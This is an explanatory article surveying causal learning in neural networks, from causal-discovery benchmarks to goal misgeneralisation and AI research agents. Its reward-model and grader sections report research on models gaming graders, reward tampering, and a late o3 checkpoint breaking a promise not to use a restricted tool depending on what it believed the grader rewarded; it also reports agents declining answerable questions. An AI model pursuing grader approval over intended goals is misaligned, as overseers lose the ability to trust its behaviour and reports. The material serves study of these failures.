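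In large graphs, many false arrows can rank above the true ones even when the AUROC is 0.87. A graph with 100 variables has 9,900 possible arrows, of which perhaps 200 exist. If 13% of the 9,700 absent arrows ranked above every true one and the rest ranked below, the AUROC would be 0.87, but about 1,260 false arrows would come first. F1 is stricter because it counts the arrows in the final graph. Averaged over all graph sizes, CDFM's F1 was between 0.55 and 0.59, depending on the number of records. PC came closest, with 0.47 to 0.53. On linear mechanisms LiNGAM beat CDFM, 0.76 to 0.67, so a specialised assumption still helps when it is roughly right.

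TabCausal scored much higher on simulated data than on real data, which shows how much performance can depend on the simulator. In its developers' tests on simulated graphs with 5 to 20 variables, its F1 was 0.81 with observational data and 0.95 when a fifth of the records were interventional. On public real data sets, the corresponding scores were 0.32 and 0.42.

### CausalArena

The four researchers behind TabCausal also built a common test for such models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods on 1,200 structural causal models:

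- 1,000 are synthetic, with 10 to 100 unnamed variables and many combinations of graph, equation and noise.
- 100 represent named processes. In one, wildfire smoke affects an official air monitor, which triggers an alert, which changes how long people stay outdoors.
- 100 contain scientific formulas, such as the one that converts a barometer reading to sea-level pressure.

Models in a public benchmark can end up in the training data of later networks, so Li and colleagues released only half of each group and plan to add new models over time.

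The table gives F1 scores for arrows inferred from 1,000 observational records per model. GIES extends GES to interventional data. Random-order regression puts the variables in a random order and predicts each from the earlier ones, so it shows what a method can score without information about the arrows' direction.

| Method | Synthetic | Named processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
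| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| CauScale | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Arrow | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| AVICI | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random-order regression | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

FoundCause clearly leads, but GIES, a search algorithm that needs no training, beats most of the other networks. Arrow and AVICI are only slightly better than random-order regression on the synthetic models. CDFM's advantage on large graphs disappears here. With 100 variables, its F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.56 for FoundCause.

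More data did not always help. When the number of records rose to 10,000, Arrow's F1 fell from a peak of 0.36 to 0.33 and CauScale's from 0.41 to 0.35. Arrow had trained on tables with at most 2,000 records, so it had never seen a table that large. PC and GES have a guarantee for unlimited data under their assumptions, but trained networks have no comparable guarantee against this kind of failure.

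Li and colleagues also checked whether the networks' scores depended on how similar the test worlds were to their training worlds. For each network, they treated the kinds of graph, equation and noise mentioned in its documentation as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. They compared its F1 on each group with the average for four search algorithms, including PC and GIES. FoundCause scored about 60% higher than this average on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds. TabCausal scored about 26% higher on familiar kinds and 22% higher on unfamiliar ones.

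This test is much milder than the one on which Montagna and colleagues found near-chance results, so the two findings need not conflict. Every synthetic model in the arena mixes at least two kinds of equation or noise, and a network's score on that model counts towards every kind it contains. Part of a network's score on "unfamiliar" equations therefore comes from arrows with familiar equations.

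### From synthetic to real tables

The ranking changed when Li and colleagues used 13 real data sets with published causal graphs. These include the immune-cell measurements from the previous section, records from an online shop's computer systems, and experiments with two laboratory devices whose causal structure is known.

| Model | CausalArena, synthetic | CausalArena, real | Developers' own real-data result |
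|---|---|---|---|
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.73 (one laboratory device) |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.32 (the same 13 data sets) |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 (14 real and semi-synthetic data sets) |

FoundCause ranked first on the synthetic models but scored well below the other two on these 13 data sets. In the TabCausal paper's test on the same data sets, random-order regression scored 0.24 and GIES 0.29. The paper's tests may differ in some settings, but these scores suggest that FoundCause did no better than a method that orders variables at random.

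The developers' figures may be correct. CDFM's 0.73 comes from a device that passes light through a tunnel, where the physical causes are clear and little is hidden. Blöbaum and colleagues included partly simulated data, and their method only narrowly beat the best rival in F1, 0.531 to 0.516. Qiao and colleagues report that CDFM reached a weighted accuracy of 67% on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, the best of the methods they compared but far below the 97% that GPT-4 achieved from the variables' names.

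CausalArena also does not establish that CDFM is the best model for real data. It uses only thirteen data sets, four of them from the same online shop. TabCausal's scores varied across the data sets with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the 0.05 gap between it and CDFM is weak evidence of a real difference. Li and colleagues add that nobody has independently verified the published graphs. The reversal is better evidence that success on simulated data does not predict success on real data. Even the best average score, 0.39, is too low to rely on an individual arrow without further evidence.

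### Predicting effects without a graph

Someone choosing a treatment may need to know its effect rather than the causal graph. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes networks that estimate effects directly, such as Do-PFN and CausalPFN. Such a network trains on many simulated worlds, for which the simulator can calculate the effect of any treatment. On a new problem, it receives records of people's characteristics, treatments and outcomes as context. It then predicts the outcome for a given person and treatment without changing its weights.

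These networks also depend on assumptions. Stith and colleagues focus on the common case in which the recorded characteristics include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and note that observational data cannot test this assumption. In the drug example from the introduction, a network trained on worlds without hidden confounders could learn to adjust for blood pressure, as the health minister did. If the table had no column for blood pressure, nothing in it would lead the same network to adjust the raw survival rates.

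A second assumption is that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. If physicians gave the drug to all patients with high blood pressure, no record would show how such patients fare without it. The network would still return an estimate for these patients, but it would depend more on the simulated worlds from the network's training than on the hospital's records.

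## Goal misgeneralisation as mistaken causal attribution

A causal mistake matters more when a network acts on it. Networks that imitate an expert or learn from rewards are rarely asked about causes explicitly, but their training data leave open what made the expert act or what produced the reward. An agent can be wrong about these causes and still perform perfectly in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when such an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

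### Copying the brake light

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network trained without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

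Suppose a driver brakes once, for 50 frames, in a 1,000-frame recording. A rule that brakes whenever the brake light is already on makes two mistakes, one when braking starts and one when it ends, so it predicts 99.8% of the actions correctly. On the road, the same rule never brakes, because the light stays off until something else presses the pedal.

The light is an effect of braking, but it also predicts further braking. Whatever made the driver brake and so turned on the light, such as a pedestrian, is probably still there a moment later. This correlation holds only while the expert drives, because once the network drives, its own actions control the light. A robust network therefore has to predict what the expert would do if someone else switched the light on or off by hand, and the expert would ignore it.

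To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. Networks with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. In an earlier driving study they cite, giving a network the car's past positions lowered its prediction error on held-out recordings from 0.989 to 0.834 but raised its average number of collisions from 3.38 to 6.49, although collisions varied widely.

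The proposed remedy searches for the true causes by intervention. A single network first learns to imitate the expert from random subsets of the input variables, with the others hidden, which gives one driving policy for each subset. The agent then tries policies in the environment and records each episode's total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each variable raises or lowers the reward, and the agent tries promising subsets more often. Thirty variables have about a billion subsets, but the regression has only 30 effects to estimate. In another version, an expert says what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

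After tens of episodes in the two control tasks, the search found the true causes and came close to the performance of networks without the misleading input. Expert queries also helped in these tasks, but not in the Atari games. The method needs variables that separate causes from misleading cues. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the variables by rotating them, the average reward in one task fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

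In earlier experiments, researchers had inserted the misleading variable themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a more common case, in which a network infers the previous action from a history of observations and repeats it. Knowing that the previous action is the misleading cue allows a simpler remedy that needs no trials in the environment.

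Some researchers dispute the causal diagnosis and blame covariate shift, in which the network's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the expert's data. The two explanations are compatible, because the shift most harms networks that rely on the wrong cue. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved under either explanation. Each known case has needed its own fix or the general but labour-intensive remedy of asking an expert during training. In the robot controller that the paper studies, copying one of the inputs solves part of the imitation task exactly, so no amount of data would train the controller not to copy it.

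### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that lead to more reward, so it does not need an expert to copy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this training can produce a similar error. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a randomly generated level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

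When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill.

Moving right caused reward in training only because it led to the coin. The agent's behaviour fits a model in which the right-hand end itself produces the reward. This model and the correct one predict the same reward in every training level and differ only after an intervention on the coin's position. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and doing so in more levels improved it further. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent, ACE, generalised correctly after it continued to learn on levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards there.

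Langosco and colleagues found similar errors in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It still relied on location when the cheese appeared anywhere within a small region around the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape was the right choice, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

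In another game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest brings a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that show the keys it already held.

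Unlike a brake light, a key is a real cause of reward. An extra key lets the agent open another chest when there are five keys and ten chests, but not when there are ten keys and five chests. The effect the agent had learned was real in training but depended on a shortage of keys.

The agents in these experiments consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to images of the end of the level, with no measurable difference between images with and without a coin. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards, and neither proxy was the coin.

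### Competence without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation by three conditions: in the new situation, the model is capable of pursuing the intended goal, its behaviour doesn't fit that goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. A model counts as capable if a little extra training or a different prompt would be enough to make it succeed. These conditions distinguish an agent that skilfully reaches the wrong place from one that runs into walls at random. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

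It also applies outside reinforcement learning, as one of their examples shows. The language model Gopher received ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values to ask for.

| Task | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect apples, using shields against monsters | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Episodes of 200 steps, in which the monsters often die out | Collects too many shields and too few apples |
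| Chop trees, which regrow faster when more are left | An unskilled agent earns more by chopping faster | The agent's own skill makes trees scarce | Destroys almost all the trees |
| Evaluate an expression | Two unknown values | No unknown values | Asks questions such as "What's 6?" |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner visits them in the right order | A partner visits them in the wrong order | Follows the partner and scores worse than random |

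The agent in the apple game never received a reward for picking up a shield, so its training data contained the information it needed to tell the goals apart. Pursuing shields as a goal reduced its reward only slightly in short episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved correctly. In the sphere task, the agent kept following its partner even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

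Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming, in which the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. The two can be hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative when answering harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice.

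Shah and colleagues designed most of these examples to produce the error, so the examples do not show how often it occurs in practice. The most direct remedy they suggest is more varied training, but a developer has to anticipate what needs to vary. For example, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might have learned to book restaurants instead of finding out how its user wanted to meet.

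### Why rare mistakes cost little reward

In CoinRun, the share of levels with a moved coin made a large difference. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse how training depends on this share in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if the agent can lose reward by pursuing the proxy goal there.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 999 of every 1,000 training levels. One agent always goes to the corner, while another looks for the cheese but has a 1% chance of getting stuck in each maze.

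| Agent | Average reward in training | Average reward when the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.999 | 0 |
| Looks for the cheese, sometimes gets stuck | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Training for average reward favours the first agent, because its mistaken goal lowers that average by 0.001, while the second agent's clumsiness lowers it by 0.01. The distinguishing levels also provide little training signal, since a batch of 256 levels has a 23% chance of containing one.

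The first theorem generalises this example. Rewards are scaled so that an agent's total in a level lies between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training levels, one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. Its average reward there falls short of the best possible by more than β × C, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment and C is a lower limit on how much reward pursuing the proxy can lose in each of them. With ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy within 0.01 of the best average in training could fall more than 0.9 short in deployment. The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy. Which policy it finds depends on tendencies such as simplicity bias.

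The proposed alternative is to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the reward the agent loses in a level compared with the best possible policy. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. In the example, the adversary would always move the cheese away from the corner. The first agent's regret would then be 1 and the second agent's only 0.01, so the ranking reverses.

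The second theorem shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, which makes the minimum worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε of reward in each level, and so at most ε on any mixture.

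This guarantee resembles the condition in Richens and Everitt's theorems that an agent makes good decisions under every shift, but here that condition is a training objective. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can produce, and it assumes the reward is correct in all of them, including the unusual ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze: one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Apart from control runs, between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. With ordinary training on random levels, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. These results suggest that the 2% threshold from CoinRun is not a general rule.

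In practice, an algorithm has to approximate the adversary. A simple version stores levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and replays them. Another version, ACCEL, also makes small changes to these levels. With all the regret-based methods, the agent learned the right goal in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the best possible reward was known exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes, even with the smallest nonzero share of distinguishing levels.

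That knowledge is rarely available, so the practical alternative was to use the highest reward the agent had earned in a level. In the key maze, this made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earned a high reward there by chance, and the algorithm underestimated how much better the agent could have done. An adversary also cannot replay levels it never encounters. When none of the training levels were distinguishing, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create such levels.

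### Reward models

A simple rule defines the correct reward in the mazes, but for a task such as writing a helpful answer, developers often train a reward model. This is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Like the critic in CoinRun, the reward model has to learn from examples what makes an outcome good.

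Suppose people always prefer the more accurate answer, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. A reward model that recognises accuracy correctly in only 80% of pairs will predict preferences better by measuring length. Relying on length does little harm as long as the reward model only ranks existing answers. But a language model trained on those scores can make its answers longer without making them more accurate. This is an intervention on length, and it breaks the correlation that the reward model relied on.

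*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called Crome, which creates training pairs by intervention. A language model first lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities, which teaches the reward model to respond to that quality. Other pairs differ mainly in irrelevant respects, and the reward model learns to score them as ties. Developers do not need to know in advance which irrelevant features are misleading.

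Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, and by up to 13.2% in one category. The method depends on the language model's list of qualities. If the list includes a quality that accompanies good answers without making them better, the reward model will learn that mistake from the rewritten pairs.

### When the grader produces the reward

These remedies suggest that better causal learning could cure goal misgeneralisation. An agent that understood why it received rewards in CoinRun would go for the coin. But when language models are trained, the immediate cause of reward is a grader, which may be a program, a reward model or a person. The reward depends on the grader's score, even when the score doesn't reflect the quality of the work.

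An accurate causal model of reward may therefore identify the grader, rather than what the designer wanted, as the cause of reward. This is an inference from how training works, not an experimental result. If it is right, the remedies that work in CoinRun have a limit. The reward penalises "move right" whenever the coin is somewhere else, but it never penalises "do whatever the grader rewards", because that strategy earns the highest available reward even when the grader is wrong. Measured by the grader's scores, a perfect reward-seeker has no regret in any situation, so the adversary cannot find one where it scores below the best possible.

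*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly notes that reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its rewards, can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on what they believe about their graders. Because a model may distrust a prompt's description of its grader, they changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, textbooks and research papers. One copy of a model learned that its grader prefers one style of code and that another authority, such as its users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse.

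The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style. If a model uses the style in 80% of its programs when the grader supposedly likes it, and in 30% when the other authority does, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model whose preference for the style doesn't depend on who likes it would use it equally often in both cases and have a gap of zero.

The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a reinforcement learning run. The gap tended to grow from early to late stages, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. The honesty of later versions also depended more on what they believed the grader rewarded. In one scenario, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended strongly on whether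 it had learned that the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task, while the early version showed only a small difference.

Two checks support the measure. Other researchers had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. On one style, that version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one particular authority, the test of short programs identified that authority each time.

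The o3 run included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

### Does varied training help or hurt?

Varied training helped the agents in CoinRun, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model where enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

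A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, split evenly between environments, and each update makes a strategy 1% more common if the strategy was useful. A trick that works in only one environment benefits from the updates there, while a general strategy benefits from all of them. With two environments, the general strategy grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, relative to each trick. With ten, the factor is 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,700. A general strategy that starts out 1,000 times rarer than the tricks would remain rarer with two environments but overtake them with ten.

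The same calculation favours any strategy that works everywhere, including trying to do what the user wants. Reward-seeking has an advantage over that strategy only where the grader's scores don't match what the user wants. Better grading would reduce this advantage, but would not by itself remove reward-seeking that a model has already learned.

### The case against

Accurate knowledge of what causes reward also does not determine a model's goal. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, and a model can behave well without considering its grader. It might understand exactly how grading works and still act on other motives.

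A model could also learn a mistaken goal other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. The causal chain continues past reward, because reward affects which tendencies training strengthens. A good model of the whole chain therefore does not single out the grader.

The main experimental result may not generalise. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) is a small replication of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the o3 experiments. It applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ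 in too many ways to tell what caused the different results.

Developers may also be able to influence which traits spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, in which a behaviour's growth depends on how common it is at the start and how much the reward function favours it. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted gains in each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The equation also predicted, from measurements taken before reinforcement learning, whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Developers could use these predictions to change a reward function before training. However, a reward-seeker that behaves well while a grader is watching earns the same reward as a model with the intended goal, so the reward function can't select against it.

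Training can target good traits directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. The model improved on general alignment tests and in areas the training had not covered, and it resisted prompts to adopt a harmful persona. This replicated an earlier OpenAI result, but the effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their training data were not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

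Højmark and colleagues give a reason for caution about such successes. A reward-seeker that believes its grader values honesty will also do well on honesty tests. One way to tell a reward-seeker from an honest model would be to give two copies of the improved model opposite beliefs about whether the grader values honesty, and check whether both remain honest.

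## Reliability of AI systems that automate research

Most tests of AI research systems score the final result, much as a grader scores a language model in training. A system can therefore score well while being wrong about what caused its results. This mistake is harmful even when the result is good, because other researchers use the explanation to choose the next drug target or experiment. The problem takes different forms in models that predict experimental results, agents that analyse existing data, and agents that run experiments themselves.

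### Predicting the results of experiments

Biologists can switch genes on or off with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form roughly 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Several groups have therefore trained large networks to predict the effects of switching genes on or off.

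In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper on predicting such effects, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep-learning models with very simple baselines and found that the models did no better. One data set came from cells in which researchers had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the single-gene activations and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the remaining pairs.

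The main baseline adds the two single effects. If activating gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and activating gene B lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 1.5. Every network had a larger error than this baseline. The baseline cannot predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, but the networks were no better at finding them than a second baseline that predicts no change.

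For genes that researchers had not altered in the training data, no network consistently predicted effects more accurately than the average effect of all the training interventions. That average is the same whichever gene is altered, so it is useless for choosing between genes. Its error can still be low because many interventions disturb cells in similar ways.

The causal hierarchy theorem does not explain these failures, because the training data included interventions. The kind of data still mattered. A linear model improved when its numerical descriptions of genes came from other intervention experiments, while descriptions from networks trained on undisturbed cells worked only slightly better than random numbers.

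*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) argues that common error measures barely separate good predictions from uninformative ones, and that deep networks do beat the average on better measures. This weakens the negative result but does not reverse it, because the average is easier to beat than a well-chosen linear model.

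### Analysing data with a known causal story

An agent that analyses existing records has to decide what those records can establish before it calculates anything. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve agents on this decision. A program draws a random structural causal model and generates records from it, and a language model turns the causal model's graph into a story. The agent receives the story and the records, and can write and run code. It often has to estimate probabilities from noisy data, whereas CLadder supplies them in the question. For some questions, the correct response is to decline to answer.

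In one story, a subsidy and soil permeability determine whether farmers irrigate. Irrigation and less permeable soil both increase erosion. Permeability is missing from the records, which makes it a hidden confounder. The subsidy seems to make it possible to estimate irrigation's effect without the permeability data, because it affects erosion only through irrigation. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

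Suppose, using invented numbers, that the subsidy raises the share of irrigated fields from 20% to 60% and average erosion by 0.8 tons per hectare. Dividing 0.8 by the 0.4 increase in the share gives an effect of 2 tons per hectare, but only for fields that farmers irrigated because of the subsidy. Nobody in the story irrigates impermeable soil, so the records don't determine the effect there or the average effect over all fields.

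Leban and colleagues tested the agents on a 100-task exam modelled on real studies and a harder 200-task exam, running each exam three times. Every agent recovered the causal graph from the stories almost perfectly. The most common reasoning error was claiming an effect that the graph does not identify, usually when the story contained an instrument. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for five of the agents.

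| Agent | Realistic exam, answers | Realistic exam, abstentions | Hard exam, answers | Hard exam, abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | 95.8 | 77.9 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0 | 48.0 | 85.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4 | 45.8 | 81.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.5 | 29.1 | 69.5 | 35.2 |

The "answers" columns cover questions with a definite answer, such as whether an effect is positive. The "abstentions" columns cover questions that can't be answered from the data, plus any others the agent wrongly declined. On the realistic exam, most agents answered nearly all answerable questions correctly but also answered about half of those they should have declined.

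On the hard exam, agents often made the opposite mistake with the front-door structure, in which a hidden confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome, but the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through a measured variable. Researchers can calculate this effect by combining the treatment's effect on the measured variable with that variable's effect on the outcome. Agents passed an average of 40.8% of these tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at 86.7% and Gemma at 4.2%.

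The agents were also overconfident in their estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both exams. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was sound but the interval was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra came first on the realistic exam but fourth on the hard one, largely because of poor intervals.

The stories include the causal relationships, so the exams test whether agents can use a causal graph, not whether they can discover one. The scoring is also strict, since an economist could defend the figure of 2 tons by assuming that irrigation has the same effect on every field. Giving that figure is a debatable choice if the agent states the assumption, but a mistake if it doesn't.

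### Analysing data with hidden defects

Real data do not come with a list of causes, and they often contain defects. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 203 tasks that are based on public biological data sets and cover three levels of research.

| Level | Tasks | Example of a problem | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking data | 79 | RNA from other cells contaminates a sample | 60.8% |
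| Checking an analysis | 102 | A default setting does not suit the data | 34.2% |
| Proposing a hypothesis | 22 | The evidence contradicts the model's expectation | 0.6% |

One of the analysis tasks is to find the regions of a genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The software detects narrow peaks by default, but this mark covers broad regions. With that setting, the program runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete but breaks up the regions and underestimates their total size.

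A perfect score is a demanding standard, especially for hypotheses, where the best model averaged 72.8 out of 100. Models often noticed a flaw in an analysis but still drew conclusions that were too strong. In 126 of the 425 evaluations where a model earned full credit for recognising a problem, it earned only half credit for adjusting its conclusions to match.

The models also reported flaws that did not exist. Each model received the same eight sound data sets among the defective ones, and the models accepted them in only 19 of 64 evaluations. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of the eight and GPT-6 Astra accepted one. Astra hardly ever declined an answerable question in the tests by Leban and colleagues, so a model that judges well when to hold back in one setting may not do so in another. The comparison between individual models is rough because there were only eight sound data sets.

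The models differed just as widely in how they responded to surprising evidence. When the evidence contradicted a model's stated expectation, Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92.3% of cases and Astra in none. Astra often gave a good reason for declining, but it declined every time, so it could not have been distinguishing strong evidence from weak.

Skill also varied by field. GLM-5.3 scored 100 on checking data about protein structure and 3.5 on analysing CRISPR experiments. Huang and colleagues found that models ranked similarly across fields on computing effort, but much less consistently on quality of judgement. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how far a laboratory can trust an agent with its own kind of data.

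### What experiments add

The limits on learning from passive data don't apply to an agent that can intervene. For example, it could give the drug from the introduction to randomly chosen patients and measure the effect without knowing about their resistance.

Gradient descent can also teach a system to choose experiments. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to propose interventions. At each step, the language model proposes four. The system measures how much each one would improve a copy of its current causal model, then carries out the best. Training makes the language model more likely to propose interventions like the best of the four and less likely to propose ones like the worst.

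The training uses only this ranking because the improvements shrink as the causal model gets better. An early experiment might lower the error 500 times as much as a late one, but the ranking of two candidate experiments usually stays the same.

In a system with five variables, ACE reached a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a method that chooses experiments by their expected information. With 30 variables, its error was 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for random choice. ACE directed 99.8% of its interventions at the direct causes of colliders. This makes sense because learning an equation with several inputs requires varied combinations of them, which setting the inputs directly provides.

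ACE starts with the correct causal graph and learns only the equations, so it does not show that a network can discover the graph by experiment. It also runs all four candidate interventions on the simulated system before choosing one, which would be expensive in a laboratory.

### Misreading an experiment

An AI agent can run the right experiment and still misinterpret the results. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents design drones that must survive bad weather and enemy attacks. An agent can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before it submits a final design. It learns how many return, but sees damage only on those that do.

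In one scenario, a working antenna helps enemies detect the drone, so the surviving drones tend to have broken antennas. An agent that mistakes this damage for a weakness will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones. The mistake comes from selection bias, because the agent can inspect only the drones that survive. Although the choice of design was an intervention, the damage reports that followed were a biased sample.

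The best of 30 models achieved a survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 52.0% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Removing the selection bias raised the agents' average from 63.8% to 72.5%. Reports from only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, and some of the successful designs came from trial and error.

Chance probably accounts for some of the shortfall. If an agent sends out 20 drones of a design with a true survival rate of 70%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. One batch therefore cannot reliably distinguish a good design from the best one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 found a near-ideal antenna setting, saw 70% of the drones survive, and later submitted a worse setting. Chen and colleagues calculated the best possible rates from the hidden equations, so even a perfect experimenter with 200 drones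 might not reach them. The researchers also did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Correct results with wrong explanations

An agent can also get a correct result and explain it wrongly, just as a network can forecast orbits without representing the sun's gravity. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism". The agents in this study simulated a light detector embedded in ice to find out whether the arrival times of light can distinguish muons from electrons.

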